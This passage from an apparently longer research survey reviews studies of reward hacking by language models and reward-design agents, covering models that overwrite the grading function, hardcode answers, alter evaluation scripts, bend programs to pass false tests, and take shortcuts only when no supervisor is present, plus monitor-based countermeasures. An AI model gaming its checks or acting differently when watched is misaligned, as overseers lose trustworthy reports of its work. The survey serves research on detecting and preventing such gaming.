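The second experiment is more convincing because it keeps the problems the same and changes only how much reward the model can earn by solving them honestly. It also suggests looking for exploitation first on the tasks that the agent can hardly solve. Wu and Tang also suggest that attempting honest solutions taught the model what a passing answer looks like, which led to the better exploit. This is more speculative, because the model may have produced a working rewrite by chance, which training then reinforced.

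The early warning may not appear in other settings. Wu and Tang mention a concurrent experiment in which another group trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, with a similar loophole. The prompt named the function that would grade the answer, and the model could replace it by defining its own. Before training, only 0.09% of the model's answers exploited the loophole or tried to, so a reader of 100 answers would have had a 91% chance of seeing no attempt. Yet the model learned the exploit within about 80 to 100 steps in every run without a countermeasure. After training, 79% of answers passed only the model's own version of the tests, and another 14% were correct but replaced the grader anyway.

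### Penalising or discarding flagged answers

The same researchers tested the effects of using a monitor's verdicts in training. They either subtracted a penalty from the reward of each flagged answer or discarded the answer so that it had no direct effect on the update. The verdicts came from the real tests (the ground truth), from a probe (a simple classifier that works on a model's internal activations), or from Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. They did three training runs for each combination.

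| Monitor | Accuracy during training | With a penalty | With discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 100% | About 0% of answers exploit | 0.9% of answers exploit |
| Probe | About 80% in the penalty runs | 0% of answers exploit | 1 of 3 runs learned the exploit |
| Judge | About 50% | Exploitation suppressed | 2 of 3 runs learned the exploit |

Penalizing flagged answers suppressed exploitation better than discarding them. Discarding an answer prevents the model from learning from it as a success, but doesn't discourage similar behaviour. Correct answers that also replaced the grader still earned their full reward, so replacing it became more common even when the monitor was perfect. Discarding can also fail if the monitor flags too many answers, because the few that remain, including any exploits it missed, then have a large influence on the update.

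The penalty was equal to the reward for passing the tests, so a flagged exploit earned 0.5, the same as an honest failure. That was enough with a perfect monitor. But if a monitor misses one exploit in ten, an exploit still earns

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

on average, which is more than an honest failure. GRPO can make a miss very influential. If 15 of the 16 answers to a problem earn 0.5 and one undetected exploit earns 3.5, the exploit is nearly four standard deviations above the group's average, and training reinforces it strongly.

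A larger penalty can compensate. Suppose the monitor flags a share a of exploits and a share f of honest answers. An exploit then averages 3.5 − aP under a penalty of P, and an honest failure averages 0.5 − fP, so exploitation pays less than failing only if

P > 3 / (a − f).

If a monitor is right 90% of the time on both kinds of answer, the penalty P must exceed 3.75. If it is right 70% of the time, P must exceed 7.5, and false alarms then reduce the reward for honest answers by an average of at least 0.3 × 7.5 = 2.25. The model learns nothing useful about programming from these false alarms.

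In the experiment, models trained with a perfect monitor solved more problems than a model trained without any loophole, which surprised the researchers. Models trained with less accurate monitors generally coded worse, and the correlation between monitor accuracy and coding performance across the runs was 0.75 with penalties and 0.83 with discarding. At the same accuracy, discarding harmed coding slightly less than penalising, by about 2.3% (p = 0.03). Both methods significantly reduced coding ability when the judge supplied the verdicts.

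However, accuracy did not reliably predict whether exploitation would occur. The probe was 80% accurate, and using it with a penalty prevented exploitation completely. Ground-truth verdicts with 10% of the labels flipped at random were more accurate, but one of the three runs that used them with a penalty still learned the exploit. The judge was right only about half the time but caught roughly 85% to 95% of exploits. A high catch rate probably matters most for suppression, while false alarms account for much of the damage to learning. With only three runs per combination, any single comparison could be due to chance.

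In its false alarms, the judge may have been flagging correct answers that replaced the grader. Replacing the grader is suspicious even if the ground truth counts those flags as errors. On answers from before this training, the judge's accuracy rose from 67% to 84% when the researchers also counted attempted exploits.

Wu and Tang used Haiku 4.5 as a judge too, and compared it with a score based on the trained model's activations. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences, unrelated to programming, in which one sentence takes an illegitimate shortcut and the other doesn't. The average difference between the activations h⁺ and h⁻ for 60 of these pairs gives a direction,

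d = (1/60) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻),

and the score of an answer is h · d, where h is its activation. An exploited answer had a 97% chance of scoring higher than an answer without the exploit, compared with 51% to 57% for directions based on unrelated qualities such as formality. Their best method reduces the reward of answers with above-average scores.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: exploits | Phi-4-mini: problems solved | Llama-3.2-3B: exploits | Llama-3.2-3B: problems solved |
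|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no countermeasure | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Loophole, penalty from the judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Loophole, best use of the shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Unlike an ordinary probe, the shortcut score needs no labelled exploits. But how Wu and Tang applied the score mattered more than whether they used it or the judge. When they subtracted a fixed multiple of the score from the reward instead of scaling the reward down, 64.8% of Phi-4-mini's answers still exploited the loophole, about twice as many as with the judge. They describe taking the activation from the end of the prompt, but that activation is identical for every answer to the same problem, so it couldn't separate exploits from honest answers. They presumably used activations from the answers, as they do in their analysis.

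Wu and Tang's judge left far more exploitation than the judge in the Qwen3-4B experiment did. Wu and Tang deliberately asked a general question about whether the answer exploited the evaluator, while the other prompt listed examples of exploitation. The better result with examples fits the earlier finding that a list of known mistakes helps a reward designer, but the two experiments also used different models and may have used different penalties.

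Training against a monitor can also make exploitation harder to see, because the model may learn forms of it that the monitor misses.

### Automated researchers that repair known failures

A language model might also be able to fix the problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, received scores, and tried again.

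For reward hacking, the small model was Qwen3.5-2B. The benchmarks tested whether it would pursue a stated score or reward instead of what the user wanted, and whether it would tamper with a scoring rubric. So the agents were changing a model's general tendency to exploit rewards, rather than checking the log of a training run for exploitation.

Chen and colleagues scored each method on a benchmark by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score it closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. For each of the ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. For reward hacking, the unseen benchmark was a set of text adventures in which earning reward conflicts with behaving ethically.

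The repair may have weakened the model's general ability. The method chosen to fix reward hacking lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark, by 10 points. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but their check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

The agents did not have to detect anything, because their briefing defined the failure as a specific behaviour, named the benchmarks, and gave the model's current score on each, with a one-line hint for improving it. One hint for made-up claims, for example, was to answer using only what the passage states. Other agents had already surveyed the literature, including work on why each failure arises.

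The agents still had to explain why this particular model failed and design a remedy, and each had to write down its reasoning before training. On deception, the agent behind the best method argued that the small model had learned the relevant facts but reported them differently under pressure. It built pairs of training examples that differed only in whether a statement was true or false, so that the model would learn to respond to the statement's truth. The method closed 82% of the gap. The diagnosis is sensible, but a human researcher's best proposal rested on much the same idea and cited published evidence for it. Chen and colleagues tested whether the method worked, not whether the explanation was right. Retraining without the matched pairs would be a first step toward testing the explanation.

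Selection also explains part of the result, as it does in Eureka. The agents produced roughly 150 scored methods per failure, excluding the 2.4% that Chen and colleagues identified as cheating, and the reported result is among the best of them. The 28 human researchers in the comparison covered seven of the ten failures and could not revise their proposals after seeing results. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, but this is stronger evidence for the value of many scored attempts than for the agents having understood the failures better.

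The quality of the repairs also depended on the set of benchmarks, and a single benchmark could make a failure look more fully repaired than it was. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on another.

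*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that mistakes of this kind will be common where results are hard to check. Automated research could, it argues, produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent tries to sabotage it. In the prompt-injection experiment, the related benchmarks exposed the error. For a new form of reward hacking, somebody would first have to notice the behaviour and write a test for it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to optimise against without benchmarks.

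## When the designer games its own evaluation

A designer that revises its reward function to raise a reported score is itself an optimiser, even though its weights never change. Write S(r) for the score that the designer sees after an agent trains on the reward function r, and V(r) for how well that agent does what people want. A revision from r to r′ exploits the score if

S(r′) > S(r) and V(r′) ≤ V(r).

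A designer can exploit its measure of success just as an agent can exploit a reward function. For example, a designer trying to increase a humanoid's forward progress could settle on a reward function that produces the "duck walk", because the measure doesn't penalise that gait. The training log wouldn't reveal the problem, because return and score would rise together.

The risk is greater if the designer also writes the success bonus that determines the reported success rate, because loosening the condition for the bonus raises that rate even if the agent's behavior doesn't change.

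*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares reward hacking through changes to a model's weights, selection among its outputs, and revisions to its prompts. Selection alone can make a design loop overstate its success rate. Suppose 80 reward functions are equally good and their measured success rates vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest measured rate will exceed the true rate by about 12 points on average. Revision adds to the overstatement because the designer can also learn from the feedback what raises the score.

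### A writer and a judge with the same history

In-context reward hacking is when a model exploits a score through the text in its context, without any training. Alexander Pan and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). A language model repeatedly revised tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. This summary comes from a separate group, Pan, He and colleagues, in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024). They point out that toxicity was a side effect, and tested instead whether a score can fail to reflect the quality it is supposed to measure.

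The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of a model acted as the author and another as the judge, which gave written feedback and scores from 1 to 10. The author rewrote each essay five times. Three human annotators scored each essay using the same rubric as the judge, and no annotator saw two versions from the same series of rewrites. Another copy of the model scored each version without seeing the history.

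With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Scores from the copy without the history stayed close to the human scores, so the inflation didn't come simply from using a language model as a judge. Grammar and punctuation was the only category in which human scores kept rising with the judge's.

Pan and colleagues also varied whether the author and the judge saw one or three previous rounds. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a shared context leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way. But with only 23 essays in each setting, the study could have missed a smaller gap.

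One published GPT-3.5 example shows how this might happen. The judge asked for "deeper reflection on the broader implications" of the writer's experience. The author added two general sentences about trust and leadership and changed some wording elsewhere. The judge praised the deeper reflection and raised the depth score from 7 to 9. The next printed version is identical, yet the judge lowered the details score from 9 to 7, so some of the variation in these scores is noise.

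In CARD, the success rate comes from the simulator, so a shared history can't inflate it this way. A system that relies on a language model's judgement is more vulnerable to this problem. The designer needs the history to compare its revisions, but the judge should probably see each result without that history.

GPT-4 showed less of this problem than GPT-3.5. The scores humans gave it lagged behind the judge's but rose in later rounds. Both models are old, and a stronger model might avoid the problem altogether.

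### Newer models still follow false feedback

*Bridging Online and Offline RL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on programming problems. This is a different group from the one behind the automated researchers. After each attempt, the model saw one public test that its program had failed, and it could revise the program up to eight times. Hidden tests determined whether the program was correct.

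On 184 problems, the researchers swapped the expected outputs of two public tests. For example, if the task were to add two numbers, the tests might require 1 and 1 to give 5, and 2 and 3 to give 2. No correct program could pass either test, but the other public tests remained valid. The table shows the share of programs that were correct.

| Model | First attempt | After 1 revision | After 8 revisions |
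|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.7% | 34.3% | 34.7% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 30.2% | 25.5% | 25.0% |

All four did worse after revising. Claude had improved with each revision on the original problems, so the false tests reversed the effect of revision.

The researchers counted a revision as a hack if the model had just seen a false test and changed its program to pass it, while still passing every valid public test. They found 879 hacks by GPT-5 and 698 by Claude. About one in ten series of revisions contained a hack for each model, with 16 series per problem. In most models, the most common kind of hack was "semantic drifting", in which the model solves a different problem that makes the false test seem correct. Someone reading the code could miss this more easily than a hardcoded answer.

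GPT-5's accuracy fell and recovered on alternate turns. Chen and colleagues attribute this to GPT-5 following the latest feedback each time, so that a valid test would undo the damage from a false one. This can't explain recovery from the hacks they counted, because those programs already passed all the valid public tests. GPT-5 may have corrected those programs when the prompt asked it to check for hidden cases after it passed every public test.

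"Gaming" may be too strong a word for some of this, because the models had little reason to suspect the tests and many seem to have concluded that they had misunderstood the problem. But a reward designer that relies on a faulty log can do the same damage without trying to cheat. In CARD's cube-lifting dialogue, for example, the model kept adjusting its reward weights in response to scores that were probably wrong.

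### Training models to resist false feedback

Chen and colleagues' main contribution is Cobalt, a method for training models to revise code. They collect series of attempts from a reference model and cut them off at different points. The model in training then writes the next program, and its reward depends mainly on how many tests that program passes. Cobalt made the models better programmers, but they also produced more hacks when they were later given false tests.

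| Model | Before training | After Cobalt | After Cobalt with false tests added |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 8B | 61 | 196 | 119 |
| Qwen3 8B | 229 | 855 | 85 |

A model that programs better has more correct programs to spoil, but this explains only a small part of the increase in hacks. First-attempt accuracy rose from 30% to 40% for R1-Distill and from 39% to 47% for Qwen3, while hacks more than tripled for both. The researchers suspect that training only on valid tests teaches a model to follow feedback without questioning it.

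To counter this, they added copies of the saved attempts in which the feedback came from swapped tests. Qwen3's accuracy on the problems with false tests then rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over eight revisions, whereas without the copies it fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. R1-Distill's accuracy still fell by the eighth revision, but by less than it had without the copies. Final accuracy on a separate set of valid problems changed little, with Qwen3 half a point lower and R1-Distill a point higher.

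This is good evidence that models can learn to doubt one kind of false feedback. But the evaluation used the same kind of swap as the training, so it doesn't show whether models would notice a different fault, such as a success counter that always reads zero.

### A longer history doesn't always help

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) placed language models in small grid worlds, each with an observed reward and a hidden score for the intended behaviour. One is a simplified boat race in which the agent is meant to complete laps but is rewarded for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two tiles. It mentioned in its reasoning that it had been oscillating, but carried on.

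The model detected the repetition but did not change its behaviour. However, the prompt had not mentioned laps, so the model may have lacked the information to identify the repetition as a problem. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. A version of the same model that reasons at length scored 48.4 without that instruction, slightly above the approximate maximum of 45.

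Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models in a world with a shortcut that incurs a penalty only when a supervisor is present. Lengthening the record of past actions and observations from 2 to 10 steps didn't stop the models from learning to take the shortcut. This is only weak evidence against CARD's claim about its dialogue history, because training rewarded the shortcut and episodes without a supervisor gave no sign that it was unwanted. CARD's history at least contains the success rates of earlier versions.

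### Human designers overfit too

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when people tune rewards this way. Its survey is the source of Eureka's 92% figure. The study used the small world with food and water that Muslimani and colleagues later adopted, where the true objective is to avoid hunger for as many steps as possible. A reward function assigns one number to each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

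They trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the true objective. The rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a Kendall correlation of only 0.07, so a function's performance with one discount factor barely predicted its performance with the other.

Thirty experts had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. Sixteen of them (53%) submitted reward functions that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts. Many had scored how good each state was without considering how rewards add up over an episode. One such function made it optimal to drink water indefinitely.

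Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 experts (68%) overfitted their reward functions. They counted an expert as overfitting if a function the expert had tried but not submitted did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. The threshold was 20,000 more steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, an average of only 4 per 200-step episode. With several functions and three algorithms to compare, chance may account for some of the 15 cases. The test didn't use the experts' own algorithms, so it doesn't show that the submitted functions were the best ones for those algorithms.

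Some of the differences were too large to dismiss, though. One expert abandoned a reward function that produced about 28 steps without hunger per episode and submitted one that produced about 0.2 with the same algorithm.

The experts' measure of success was correct, so their overfitting differs from exploiting a bad score. A language model could overfit in the same way even if a program selects the model's reward functions by the true objective, as in Eureka. This does no harm if people only use the reward function with the same algorithm and settings, but it matters if they want to reuse it with different ones.

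### Judging revisions by a signal the designer doesn't see

A designer may game a score it can influence, so the natural safeguard is to show it one signal and judge its revisions by another. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents received the original code and data for 12 scientific tasks and tried to improve the reported metric. They gamed the evaluation on five tasks, for example by reporting results for a favourable part of the test data or by modifying the evaluation script. *SpecBench* (2026) measures this kind of problem by comparing a coding agent's pass rate on tests it can use with its pass rate on tests it never sees.

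Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, give the most useful evidence on what changes when an agent can't see everything. They asked Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, to identify Quran verses in noisy speech transcripts. Each agent revised its code repeatedly and kept changes that reduced an error score, on which a program that did nothing scored 2.0.

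In the first study, the agents could see their score on all 258 recordings, and the failure reports included the correct answers. Codex's three final programs each contained 19 to 41 hardcoded verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. One of Codex's programs matched a specific garbled transcript directly to its answer.

For the second study, the researchers set aside 107 recordings, removed the correct answers from the failure reports, told the agents about the withheld recordings, and isolated the runs from each other. The hardcoded answers disappeared. The table gives the average error over three runs.

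| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second study, visible recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study, withheld recordings | 0.121 | 0.085 |

The last row leaves out the error for recordings that aren't recitations. The withheld set had only two of these, and a single mistake on them worsened one Codex run's result by 0.5.

Hiding the answers prevented memorisation but did not make the visible score reliable. Codex wrote the better program for the main task, yet in two of its three runs the error on withheld recordings was roughly ten times the visible error.

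Withholding the answers did not obviously worsen performance. Claude's visible error was slightly lower without them, and Codex's earlier advantage came partly from memorised answers. But the recordings differed between the studies, and the first study had no withheld set for comparison. Four things also changed at once, so it is unclear which one stopped the hardcoding. Askarbekuly and colleagues recommend a follow-up that varies only whether the agents know about the withheld recordings.

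*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports that research agents which never saw the judge's rubric did not deliberately exploit the judge, but it did not compare them with agents that could see the rubric. In the case closest to exploitation, an agent set an important parameter of its own model by hand, then supported its conclusion with a score calculated on data from that model. An agent can therefore still invent an easier measure when the official one is hidden.

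In reward design, the designer needs both the success rate and the term totals to diagnose a failed run, so withholding either one completely would be a mistake. It is better to show the designer the success rate, term totals and failed episodes from one set of starting positions, then judge the revised reward function on other starting positions with new training seeds. The extra work is mostly computation.

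A program can use a hidden check to determine when to roll back a revision, but the check doesn't improve the revisions. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, keeping Claude's first programs would have prevented its entire decline on the problems with false tests.

New starting positions also won't expose a fault in the measure. If both sets measure only forward progress, the duck walk will pass on both. A person watching videos could reject it, but without being told the reason, the designer would have to guess what was wrong with a run that looked successful in its log. It would be better to tell the designer about the duck walk and have other people judge the next version without seeing the earlier ones. Passing a check is weaker evidence once the designer has revised its code to satisfy that check, so the final judgement needs a measure that played no part in the revisions.
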